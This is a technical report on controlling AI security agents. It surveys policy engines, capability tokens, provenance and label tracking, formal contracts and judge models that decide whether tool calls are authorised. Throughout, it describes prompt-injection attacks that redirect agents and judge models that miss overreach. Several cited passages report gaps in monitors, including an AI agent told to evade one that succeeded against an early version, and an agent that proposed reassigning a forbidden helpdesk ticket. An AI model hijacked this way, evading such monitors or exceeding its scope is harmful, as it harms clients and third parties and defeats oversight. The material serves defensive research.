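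The policy engine can decide rules 2 and 5 almost entirely from the call. It also needs a list of test orders for rule 4, updated as the agent creates them, and a running count for rule 6. Software, not the model, has to maintain both, because a hijacked model could add any order to the list.

### One call from proposal to execution

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that makes such decisions for each call and records each approval in a capability token, a digitally signed permit for one kind of action. Suppose the testing agent wants to know whether account B can open order 1042, which belongs to account A. The call would pass through AgentCap as follows:

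1. **Proposal.** The model names the tool, the order and the account, and declares a purpose from a fixed list, such as "test access between accounts".
2. **Check of the agent.** The policy engine confirms that the agent is not in quarantine and that its trust score is high enough.
3. **Check of the request.** The tool must be in the catalogue and the purpose must be one the policy allows for it. The order and account must also have support from a trusted source.
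4. **Check of the session.** The agent must already hold valid tokens for any action that this one depends on. The new token must also not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading the stored findings and posting to a public form.
5. **Token.** If every check succeeds, the policy engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. It might last 30 seconds and cover one call.
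6. **Verification.** A separate gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining number of calls and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also confirms that the right agent is presenting it for the right action.
7. **Execution.** The gateway forwards the call to the tool and returns the result.

If a check fails, the policy engine issues no token and returns the reason to the model so that the model can try something else. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying it took 80, which is negligible next to the time a language model needs to write the request.

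The declared purpose offers limited protection because the model supplies it, and a hijacked model can supply a false one. It only stops the agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another. The token also doesn't contain the call's arguments, so AgentCap relies on trusted software to send the tool the same arguments that the policy engine checked. A designer could remove that dependence by adding a checksum of the arguments to the token.

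The trust score would need adjusting for a penetration tester. By default it starts at 0.8, and every denial or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7. Two in a row lower it to 0.39, and the agent loses permission to change anything. A third lowers it to 0.27, and the agent loses all access. A banking assistant should rarely be denied, but the testing agent could be denied every time the checkout redirects it to the payment provider, so three redirects would end the test. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so after a single denial the agent would need 79 normal results to get back to 0.8. The shop could leave redirects out of the score and count only repeated attempts to reach the same forbidden address.

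AgentCap also analyses the policy before anyone uses it. In a sample customer service policy, the analysis found that the agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. A mistake like this causes false denials, and a designer might otherwise discover it only during an engagement.

*AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds the same separation between proposing and executing an action into a runtime that other applications can embed. The runtime also keeps records that let an investigator replay a run, but the paper claims no formal guarantee of safety.

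### Where an argument came from

An agent can use a permitted tool at a permitted step and still act on behalf of an outsider who has no authority to use that tool. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

In AgentCap's example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a planted transaction record names the attacker's account as the recipient. The agent is allowed to make payments and is truthful about its purpose, so only the recipient is wrong. The policy writer therefore marks the recipient as a protected argument and labels each data source as trusted or untrusted. Software records which values each source supplied during the run and rejects the payment if the recipient appeared only in untrusted text. A recipient that the user named remains valid even if the same account number also appears in a document.

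For the testing agent, the harness can list all sixteen authorised addresses in the trusted scope and protect the address argument. A scan of 203.0.113.20 then fails whether the agent read that address in a planted review or counted past the last authorised address. This is also the natural way to express the limit in AgentCap, whose policy language has no field for a list or range of permitted values.

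Protecting every argument would stop the test. The agent learns the shop's page names and form fields from the shop itself, which is an untrusted source, and it can't examine a page if it isn't allowed to use the page's name. The policy should protect only the address, account and order number.

The policy should let the defending agent disable an account only if the account name comes from a record of a successful login, where the server has confirmed whose account it is. Allowing it to disable any account named in the server's log would be unsafe, because the log also includes failed logins, where the username is whatever the visitor typed. An intruder could get an administrator locked out by typing that administrator's name a few times.

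*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) handles values that are unknown when the task begins. Its policy specifies in advance the one lookup that may supply the value, such as a search for Alice's address in the company directory. The first successful result fixes the permitted recipient. If a later lookup returns a different address, the software withdraws the permission for the rest of the task.

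Agenra can also require that an argument come from a particular operation. In the main example, the agent may email Alice the public parts of a confidential report, so the message has to be the output of a tool that removes the private parts. That rule alone would let the agent run the tool on an attacker's text and send Alice the result, so a second rule requires the tool's input to be the report itself. A designer should therefore trace an important value back to its source, not just to the last tool that handled it.

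Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, the two sets of planted-instruction attacks that earlier defences also used:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | −11.7 points |
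| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | −5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only required the model to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect or a field it didn't label. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers also based the policies on the benchmark's tool and task descriptions, although they finalized them before running the tests. A testing firm knows less about what its agent will need, so its first policy will probably cause more false denials.

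### Fixed permissions and permissions that narrow

The nine rules stay mostly the same for five days. A tighter policy would give the agent only what its current task or step requires, but someone or something has to decide what that is. The available systems leave that decision to people, a trained program or a language model.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes causal gating, in which people specify what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Software then searches for a chain of tools that leads to the user's goal and shows the model only the next one. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has established a particular fact. For example, the tool that sends email appears only after such a step has confirmed the recipient.

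Iyer and Suresh Babu compared causal gating with an earlier method that also shows only the next useful tool but ignores risk. They used 80 invented office tasks and planted three differently worded instructions in each. With all seven language models they tried, the rate of risky calls under attack was 25% for the earlier method and zero for causal gating. The agents still completed every task that needed a risky tool, using about 17% more text.

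The zero follows almost by definition, since a model can't call a tool that the harness withholds. All seven models also had exactly the same figure, 25%, which suggests that it reflects the tasks rather than the models. Once the email tool appears, nothing in the method stops the agent from entering an attacker's address, so the check on arguments is still necessary. The researchers also show that the protection disappears if planted text can set the confirming fact.

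The method suits the defending agent better than the penetration-testing agent. For example, the defending agent's tool for isolating a laptop could stay hidden until the agent has copied the evidence and found a second source. The penetration-testing agent has no known chain of steps to its goal, because the purpose of the test is to find one.

AgentWarden, Sidik and Rokach's system, learns which tools to offer an agent. A small language model uses the user's first message to sort each session into one of six types, such as summarising or web research. A policy trained on past sessions then picks the tools. Its training rewarded finished tasks and penalised unused tools and blocked calls. For summarising, this removed 73% of the tools.

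On AgentDojo, however, it barely reduced attacks, from 90.3% to 88.9%. Planted instructions there mostly misuse tools the task needs, and a session-wide list has to include those tools. The checks on its calls also took 340 milliseconds on average, thousands of times longer than AgentCap's. Narrowing the tool list is still worthwhile because it limits what a hijacked agent can attempt, but it can't replace rules about arguments.

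Progent, a system from 2025, has a language model write the rules for each task while the agent is running. The model can make these rules too loose to stop attacks or too tight for legitimate work. In the earlier tests with false statements, nearly as many attacks succeeded against Progent as with no defence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that its rules often allowed only the values the model had expected, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap.

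*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch such mistakes before the agent starts work. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of honest work and records of past attacks. A solver, which is a program that searches for combinations of facts satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for any case in which the rules would allow something the designers have forbidden. If it finds one, the model has to revise the rules. People review the final version, which then stays fixed during a run. The model is instructed to use evidence from attacks only to remove or limit permissions, which makes it harder for an attacker to get a permission added to the rules.

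The solver can't find every mistake because it checks only for outcomes that people thought to forbid. A language model still supplies some of the facts while the agent runs, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and correct rules give the wrong answer if those facts are wrong.

The results depend heavily on the kind of task. The table covers one model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to read content to find out what to act on.

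| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ACE, which fixes an abstract plan first | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

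AgentDyn is the closer match to penetration testing, where the next target usually comes from the last reply. Progent did better than ActGov on AgentDojo and much worse on AgentDyn. But ActGov had an advantage because its rules were refined on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested on the other half. When the rules refined on AgentDojo were applied to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. When the rules refined on AgentDyn were applied to AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A testing firm should therefore expect a policy that works well on one client's site to block a lot of legitimate work on the next.

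Human review may also have helped. In an experiment without it, agents completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks under the best set of automatically written rules, and about 30% under rules written by two other models. The experiment also used a different drafting model, less material and fewer rounds of revision, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing the reviewers.

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. On AgentDojo, 6.1% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in the ActGov tests, compared with 90.3% in the AgentWarden tests. The model, the wording of the attacks and the set of test cases can all change the rate, so only comparisons within one study are very informative.

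For the shop, people could reasonably write the outer limits from the signed scope and let a model narrow them for each task. A mistake by the model could then block legitimate work but couldn't put the payment provider in scope. Progent already uses a solver to determine whether a rule change narrows or widens what the agent may do. The testing firm could automatically apply changes that narrow the agent's permissions and send any that widen them to a person.

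### Sequences of permitted calls

A series of tool calls can cause harm even when each call is acceptable on its own. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a confidential list of the company's servers, and then uploads it again with exactly the same command. A rule based only on the command must either allow both uploads or block both.

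Tether solves this by attaching a label to each file. The server list starts as "sensitive" and the report as "public". When the agent copies the server list over the report, the report becomes sensitive, and the policy engine refuses the second upload. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files, so a single rule covers long sequences.

After the shop divided its testing agent, a misled planner could still leak the list of weaknesses by posting it as a product review. If the list is labeled sensitive, the policy engine can block the post.

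But Tether also labels the model's context. Once the agent has read something sensitive, Tether labels everything it writes as sensitive too, because any of it might contain what the agent read. A testing agent that had read its own findings could no longer submit any form on the shop's site, and submitting forms is a large part of its work. This is another reason to start each test in a fresh session that can't read the findings.

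Agenra tracks how much of each permission the agent has used. A call counts against the limit even if the tool fails, because a request that seems to have failed may still have taken effect. An agent allowed to send one message therefore can't send a second by claiming that the first didn't arrive.

Limits of this kind are easy to break by accident. Suppose the testing agent may reset the password of each test account once. The policy's first permission allows one reset of account B, and its second allows one reset of account A. The engine uses the first permission that fits a request. Someone later widens the first permission to cover either account. If the agent now resets A, the engine uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't reset B but can reset A a second time, which the policy was meant to prevent.

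No rule for choosing between permissions avoids the problem entirely. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C. When the agent resets A, the engine must count the reset against one permission without knowing whether B or C comes next, and either choice can be wrong.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check each change to a policy before it takes effect. They tested the check on 51 changes they wrote. It approved all 21 that kept every previously permitted sequence of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two keeps every old sequence working but also allows a second message.

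Sub-agents can multiply limits in a similar way. In AgentCap, a sub-agent may never receive more calls than its parent has, but the published rule compares each sub-agent with the parent separately. As written, the rule would let a supervisor with ten scans give ten to each of eight sub-agents. The shop's limit of five requests a second needs one counter that all the agents share.

### What the proofs cover

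Tether and Agenra both come with proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. In each system, the proofs describe the same functions that make decisions during a run, so no separate translation can introduce an error.

| What the computer checked | What the result assumes |
|---|---|
| **Tether, any policy:** adding a permissive rule can't undo a denial, no other rule can bypass a required policy, and the order of the rules makes no difference | The software runs the policy correctly |
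| **Tether, the test policy:** seven properties hold for sequences of any length, for example that secret data never reaches an outside machine | The labels are right, and Tether has correctly identified what each command did |
| **Agenra, changes to a policy:** every sequence of calls that worked before an approved change still works after it | Calls run one at a time, and outside services answer the same way under both policies |
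| **Agenra, arguments:** a protected argument came from the operation that the policy requires | The surrounding software correctly records what each tool used |
| **Agenra, confidential data:** none reaches an outside recipient without going through a trusted release step | The labels are right, the software tracks every input, and the release step removes the secrets |

The last result holds in full only for a mathematical model of the system, and the running software satisfies a restricted form of it.

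The guarantee assumes that tool calls are made one at a time, which matters for security agents. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, so a similar system would lose the guarantee unless it queued their calls at the policy engine.

The assumption most likely to fail is that Tether correctly identifies what each command did, because a computer can copy data in many ways and the proofs apply only to copying that Tether has recognised. Sistla and colleagues tested this by generating random sequences of file operations and comparing Tether's account of each with the correct one. They also told an AI agent to get around the monitor. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps it found. That test used ten tasks in a small artificial environment, so gaps may remain.

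No proof can show that a policy matches what the shop intended. If the shop forgets to label its list of weaknesses as sensitive, Tether will correctly enforce a policy that lets the agent publish the list.

### Agents that work in a shell

The rules so far mostly assume tools with named arguments, but security agents do much of their work in a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The five levels are almost no use there, because the shell is a single tool that can do anything and its only argument is a line of text. The policy engine can determine from a command such as "python check.py" which script will run, but not which machines the script will contact.

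A designer can deal with this in three ways:

| Method | What the policy engine examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | Named arguments, such as an address and an account | The agent can do only what the designer expected |
| Reading the command | The text of the command before it runs | Scripts and variables hide the effect |
| Enforcement at the operating system | The files and network connections that the command uses | Slow, and blind to the meaning of the data |

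Typed tools are the easiest to control. The testing firm can wrap an existing port scanner in a tool that takes an address and a type of scan and builds the command from them. The model never writes the command, so the shop's rules apply exactly. AgentWarden goes further and always blocks OpenClaw's command tool. That may be acceptable for an office assistant, but a penetration tester often has to write a small program for a weakness nobody anticipated.

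Reading a command before it runs is quick and works with existing programs, but it can't cover those programs reliably. The same limit applies when a language model reads the command. Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second model reviews each action, and found that it missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

Instead, Tether observes what the command does. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request until the policy engine has decided whether to allow it. Tether translates the system calls and network requests into eleven types of basic action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows these actions, Tether applies the file changes to the real system and forwards the network requests.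 Otherwise it discards both.

The researchers replayed recorded runs of programming and system-administration agents, 344 with an attack and 1,590 without:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, normal settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 100% covers only runs in which Tether could observe and model every action. In other runs, the attack lay in the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as a harmful change to a program it was allowed to edit, and a record of system calls would not reveal it. They put the share of runs that need a model to read the content at 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other. They also refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so it will probably do worse on new ones.

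Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven involved outside machines that the task hadn't mentioned. A cautious owner might want to know about those 57 anyway. In the other 17, the agent searched a whole folder. The search opened files marked secret, so Tether treated the agent as having read them and restricted what it did next. Security agents search widely, and the defending agent does little else, so they could trigger many more of these false denials.

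Tether's current method of recording system calls slowed the experiments significantly. Tether can't track programs that keep running in the background or activity inside a database, although it can block both. It also can't yet read encrypted web traffic to real sites, which includes nearly all traffic to a modern shop. It can still read each connection's IP address, so it could block a script from connecting to the payment provider, but it couldn't enforce rule 4 because it couldn't detect which order the script requested.

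The shop's testing agent can therefore use typed tools for all contact with the site and a shell without network access for work on local files. When the agent has to write a program that contacts the shop, the program can send its requests through the same typed tool. The tool receives each request before encrypting it, so it can check the order number as well as the address. This is slower than letting the program connect directly, and tests that depend on precise timing may not work. The testing firm should ask the shop before running such a test outside the tool, because the policy could then limit only which machines the program reaches.

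## Deciding whether an action is authorised: rules, judge models and human approval

A policy engine can only enforce conditions that software can check, but a client's permission usually comes as a letter written for people. Somebody has to translate the letter into such conditions. Where this isn't possible, the designer has to leave the decision to a judge model or a person.

### From an engagement letter to a contract

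In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) propose a formal language for this translation. In their example, the letter lets an agent test all subdomains of example.com with GET and HEAD requests, the two kinds of web request meant for reading. The agent may send at most 10,000 requests and report only to the operator's dashboard.

A program called a reference monitor stands between the agent and the outside world. It receives each proposed action as an event, which records details such as the destination, the port and the kind of request. The monitor compares the event with the contract and with the events it has already allowed. It lets an event *e* through only if all five of these conditions hold:

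| Check | Condition | Possible entry for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | S(target of *e*) is true | shop.example.com and the sixteen addresses |
| Permitted effects | *e* is in E-allow | Page requests, form submissions, port scans |
| Forbidden effects | *e* is not in E-forbid | Requests of the type DELETE |
| Budget | cost of *e* + total cost so far ≤ B | 250 form submissions |
| Disclosure | D(data, destination) is true for every declared transfer | Weaknesses go only to the testing firm's report store |

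S is the scope predicate, a function that returns true or false for any target. As in the shop's nine rules, a prohibition overrides a permission. A denied event doesn't count against the budget.

The basic version of the contract can't express several of the shop's terms. An event doesn't record which page the agent requested or which account it used, so the contract can't exclude the admin panel or other customers' orders. The contract also has no end date, and it can't set a limit of five requests a second because its budgets cover the whole engagement. The designer can add the page, the account and the order number as extra fields, and a separate check can refuse all events after the fifth day. David and colleagues leave rate limits to a future extension.

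This work gives the shop a guarantee about the whole run. Let P be any finite sequence of events that the agent proposes, and let Run(P) be the events that the monitor allows. The main theorem is that Run(P) satisfies the contract for every P. The proof starts with an empty sequence, which breaks no rule, and considers one event at a time. Each new event either fails a check, which leaves the allowed sequence unchanged, or passes all five, which keeps the longer sequence within the contract. The guarantee therefore holds whether the model is honest, mistaken or hijacked. David and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean.

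The theorem is close to a restatement of how the monitor works. Its practical value lies mostly in the assumptions that it makes a designer confront:

- Every effect reaches the monitor before it happens, and none can go ahead after a denial.
- The software describes each effect correctly.
- Each event declares every transfer of data that the contract is supposed to control.
- The monitor works as designed, and nobody has tampered with it.

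The guarantee doesn't cover what an allowed request contains. If the agent hides its findings in a product review and the software doesn't declare the transfer, the monitor will allow the post. Like Tether's proofs, the guarantee can't correct mistakes in the shop's policy. David and colleagues didn't build a working monitor or measure any attacks, and they leave open how much useful testing an agent can do under a strict contract.

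The monitor has to check actions during the run rather than approve tools beforehand, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever attempt a forbidden action. Such a method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This limit matters for a testing agent that writes its own programs.

Contracts can also be combined. If the company that hosts the shop's servers has its own contract, the joint contract allows only what both allow, forbids whatever either forbids, and sets each budget to the lower of the two. Any run that satisfies the joint contract satisfies both originals, provided costs and data transfers are counted the same way in both.

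### A redirect, a shared address and a new subdomain

The testing agent requests the shop's checkout page, which redirects it to the payment provider. The monitor allowed the first request because its target was in scope. Following the redirect counts as a new event, and its target fails the scope check. As with any rule about addresses, this works only if the request tool stops at each redirect so that the monitor can check the new address.

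The checkout page may also load a script from the provider, and blocking that script could break the page the agent is supposed to test. David and colleagues suggest listing such outside hosts separately and allowing only read requests to them, sent without passwords. The shop and the provider would have to agree to this exception before the test starts.

Suppose the shop moves its website to a content delivery network, which serves many companies' sites from shared machines. The name shop.example.com now leads to an address outside the original sixteen. In the design by David and colleagues, software translates names into addresses and ports before the run, using a fixed policy for aliases. It rejects private addresses unless the contract lists them, and it keeps the result fixed for a set period so that nobody can point the name at another machine unnoticed.

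An address and a port don't identify one site on a shared machine, however, because the server chooses the site by the name in the request. A monitor that compared only addresses would let the agent request another company's site. The shop's rule should require both the right address and the right name. It should also forbid port scans of that address, because a scan affects every company on the machine. Even the page requests may need the consent of the network's owner.

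On the third day, the agent discovers a new subdomain, stage.example.com. If it resolves to 203.0.113.11, the letter already covers the machine, though the shop may not have realised that a second site runs there. If it resolves to 198.51.100.7, the letter doesn't cover it, even if the site looks like a copy of the shop.

The contract stays fixed during an engagement. David and colleagues sketch a way to extend it, in which each change request includes evidence that software can check, such as the client's signature, but they leave the details to future work. The testing firm can already use a simpler process, in which the harness blocks the new address and sends the shop an extended scope file to sign while the agent works on something else.

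A harness could use a calibrated scope classifier to decide which discoveries to ask a person about (dos Santos, 2026, *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*). The classifier is a small model that returns a probability instead of text, and it is calibrated if the things it rates at 80% turn out to be true about 80% of the time. In one example, the scope covers every subdomain of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent finds internal-staging.example.com. The scope literally includes the new site, but the client may well have meant to exclude it. The classifier might return 0.55, and the harness would then ask a person.

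This proposal has no measurements on scope decisions. On unrelated tasks, the published average gaps between stated and actual probability for the two models he discusses are about 8 and 25 percentage points. If attacking a stranger's machine is a thousand times as bad as interrupting the shop with a question, the agent should go ahead without asking only when the probability of being in scope exceeds 99.9%. A classifier that is typically wrong by eight points can't establish that, so it shouldn't authorise anything. It could still sort the questions so that the shop sees the most likely additions first.

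### What a judge model can add

Some actions pass every rule about targets and request types but still do something the client has forbidden. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real run. A client let an agent read certain helpdesk tickets but forbade it to change their owners. The agent found a page intended for internal staff and proposed a GET request, which is supposed only to read data, that would have assigned a hidden ticket to its own account. A contract that permits all GET requests to the helpdesk would let this through, and nobody could have listed the page in advance because the agent found it during the test.

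A judge model can compare the wording of the request with the client's instructions. To test how well this works, Caldwell and colleagues collected 100 runs, containing 4,897 tool calls, by agents built on five models. The tasks came from ScopeBench, a suite designed to tempt agents out of scope.

Five professional penetration testers labelled every call, knowing everything that had happened up to that point. A majority labelled 7.7% of the calls as violations, and the testers were unanimous on 88.1% of the calls. Scope is therefore partly a matter of opinion even among experts, and no judge can agree with all five testers on every call.

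The researchers then replayed the runs to eight judge models, testing each with five different amounts of context. In the table, recall is the share of violations the judge caught, and precision is the share of its rejections that were violations.

| What the judge saw besides a general policy and the proposed call | GLM-5.2: recall | GLM-5.2: precision | Claude Opus 4.8: recall | Claude Opus 4.8: precision |
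|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 2% | 55% |
| The user's request | 79% | 40% | 94% | 39% |
| The request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 86% | 45% |
| The above and summaries of the results | 86% | 51% | 86% | 45% |
| The complete run, with the agent's reasoning | 86% | 53% | 84% | 46% |

More context didn't always help. Opus caught fewer violations when it could see the earlier calls, and the recall of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 81% to 43%. Designers should therefore test a judge with the same context it will have in use.

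Caldwell and colleagues recommend two settings. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with the request and earlier calls is the cheaper one. Opus with the request alone is for clients who can't tolerate a missed violation. Converted to an average run of 49 calls, with about 3.8 violations, the results look like this:

| Per run of 49 calls | GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | Opus 4.8, request only |
|---|---|---|
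| Violations caught | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Violations missed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Cost of the judge | $0.16 | $0.21 |

GLM-5.2 misses about one violation every two runs, and Opus misses about one every four or five. Opus raises about nine more false alarms for each extra violation it catches.

An ordinary engagement should contain far fewer violations than tasks written to provoke them. In the experiment, GLM-5.2 wrongly rejected about 7.2% of legitimate calls. If that error rate and its recall stayed the same, but only 0.77% of calls were violations (a tenth of the experiment's rate), its precision would fall from 50% to about 9%. Among 10,000 calls, it would catch 67 of the 77 violations and reject about 719 of the 9,923 legitimate calls. The same calculation gives a precision of about 6% for Opus. Precision could be higher in practice, because legitimate calls may be easier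 to recognise in ordinary work than in tasks written to provoke violations.

These results come from a single run of each judge, so small differences mean little. The experiment replayed finished agent runs, so it couldn't show what an agent does after a rejection. The agent might find a legitimate alternative or reword the same action until the judge accepts it.

### What the failed policy does not show

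Without the user's request, seven of the eight judges caught almost nothing. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a static policy cannot enforce scope, but the experiment didn't test written rules such as the shop's contract, so it isn't evidence against them.

Its static policy was the same generic text for all thirty tasks, interpreted by a language model judge. The text required the judge to reject calls that the client's instruction excluded, but in this condition the judge did not receive that instruction. It could not determine which hosts or actions were off limits, so its near-zero recall isn't surprising.

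The shop's rules list the addresses, accounts and test orders of one engagement, and ordinary software applies them. The helpdesk example shows, however, that a list written in advance will miss some violations. The number is unknown, but the data set is public, so somebody could write rules for each of the thirty tasks and count how many labelled violations the rules stop.

### Manipulation and everyday use

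Caldwell and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could deceive the judges. This matters most when the judge reads what the target returns. A page could contain a false statement that the client has extended the scope, which might mislead the judge as well as the agent. Withholding the results and the agent's reasoning from the judge removes most of this risk, but the agent may still copy the attacker's words into the tool call.

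Anthropic made the same choice for the judge in Claude Code's Auto Mode. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the tool results, the judge was worse at detecting overreach.

The judge works in two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged:

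| Test of Auto Mode's judge | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreach through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic had reported. One reason was that the agent could edit files without the judge checking the edits, which violates the principle of complete mediation.

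In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. A judge checking the shop's agent could make the same mistake by treating an instruction to test the checkout thoroughly as permission to test the payment provider. This is another reason not to let the judge override the address rule.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recorded programming sessions. The judge missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate test of planted instructions, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Auto Mode on. But the success rate was only 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran without Auto Mode, so this test is weak evidence of how much the judge contributed.

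### Setting autonomy by kind of action

The shop has to decide which actions its defending agent may take alone. In an interview with IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel recommends basing this decision on each action's consequences. An agent can gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval, because the effect is limited and easy to undo. It should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation or change who has access to what.

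The shop can record these decisions in a table, with a separate row for each kind of action instead of one level of autonomy for the whole agent:

| Kind of action | Cost of a mistake | What the agent may do | Who is responsible | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Exposes staff data but changes nothing | Act alone | Head of security | A search unrelated to any alert |
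| Isolate an ordinary laptop | One employee can't work for an hour | Act alone, up to five a day | Analyst on duty | Two wrong isolations in three months |
| Disable a clerk's account | One clerk is locked out | Act alone, up to five a day | Analyst on duty | Two wrong lockouts in three months |
| Disable an administrator's account | Nobody may be left to stop an intruder | Propose; a person approves | Head of security | A change of administrators |
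| Isolate the warehouse machine | Deliveries stop | Propose; a person approves | Warehouse manager | A backup machine becomes available |
| Email customers about a breach | Nobody can recall the message | Write a draft; a person sends it | Legal department | A change in the law |
| Wipe a laptop | Evidence may be gone for good | Nothing; a person does it | Head of security | Reliable automatic copying of evidence |

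Every permission should also expire on a set date unless someone renews it. A change of model should prompt a review of every permission in the table, because the agent's record with the old model may not be a reliable guide to its behaviour with the new one.

The daily limits exist because many small reversible actions can add up to a large one. An intruder who tricked the agent into isolating every laptop would shut down the office, even though each isolation is easy to undo. Whether an action is reversible also depends on what happens before it is undone. If the agent disables an administrator's account, the administrator can get it back in a minute, but can't undo what an intruder did during the hour the account was disabled.

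A designer can sometimes justify more autonomy by making an action easier to undo. For example, moving a suspicious file to a locked folder stops it from running almost as well as deleting it does, and anyone can restore it later.

Some requests will arrive when nobody is available to approve them, and the shop has to decide in advance how to handle them. An unanswered request from the testing agent should count as refused. If the defending agent does nothing, an attack could continue, so the harness might end the administrator's current sessions and ask for a new login, which disrupts a real administrator very little.

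Software has to enforce the table, as with the testing agent's rules. Slankamenac advises that if a limit really matters, the agent shouldn't have the permission unless the workflow includes an approval step.

### How much reviewing this creates

A judge model adds work if a person has to review every call it rejects. The table estimates the review time from the overall rejection rates in ScopeJudge, which are 13.3% for GLM-5.2 when given the request and earlier calls, and 18.8% for Opus when given only the request. The numbers of calls are invented, and each review is assumed to take two minutes.

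| Calls that the judge checks in a day | Reviews with GLM-5.2 | Time | Reviews with Opus 4.8 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agent: all 1,000 calls | 133 | 4.4 hours | 188 | 6.3 hours |
| Defending agent: all 3,000 calls | 399 | 13.3 hours | 564 | 18.8 hours |
| Defending agent: only its 60 changes to accounts and machines | 8 | 16 minutes | 11 | 23 minutes |

The rates come from testing agents, so they are only a rough guide to a defending agent. The choice of which calls to check affects the load much more than the choice of judge. Log searches don't change anything, so rules can control them, and leaving them out of the checks removes nearly all of the defending agent's reviews. Even at a tenth of the violation rate, GLM-5.2 would still reject about 79 of the testing agent's 1,000 calls, and only about seven of those would be real violations.

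### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Auto Mode's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

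Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so a security analyst protecting a real company would probably do better. The decline over a session should still concern the shop, because the person reviewing 133 rejected calls would get beyond the fiftieth before the day was half over.

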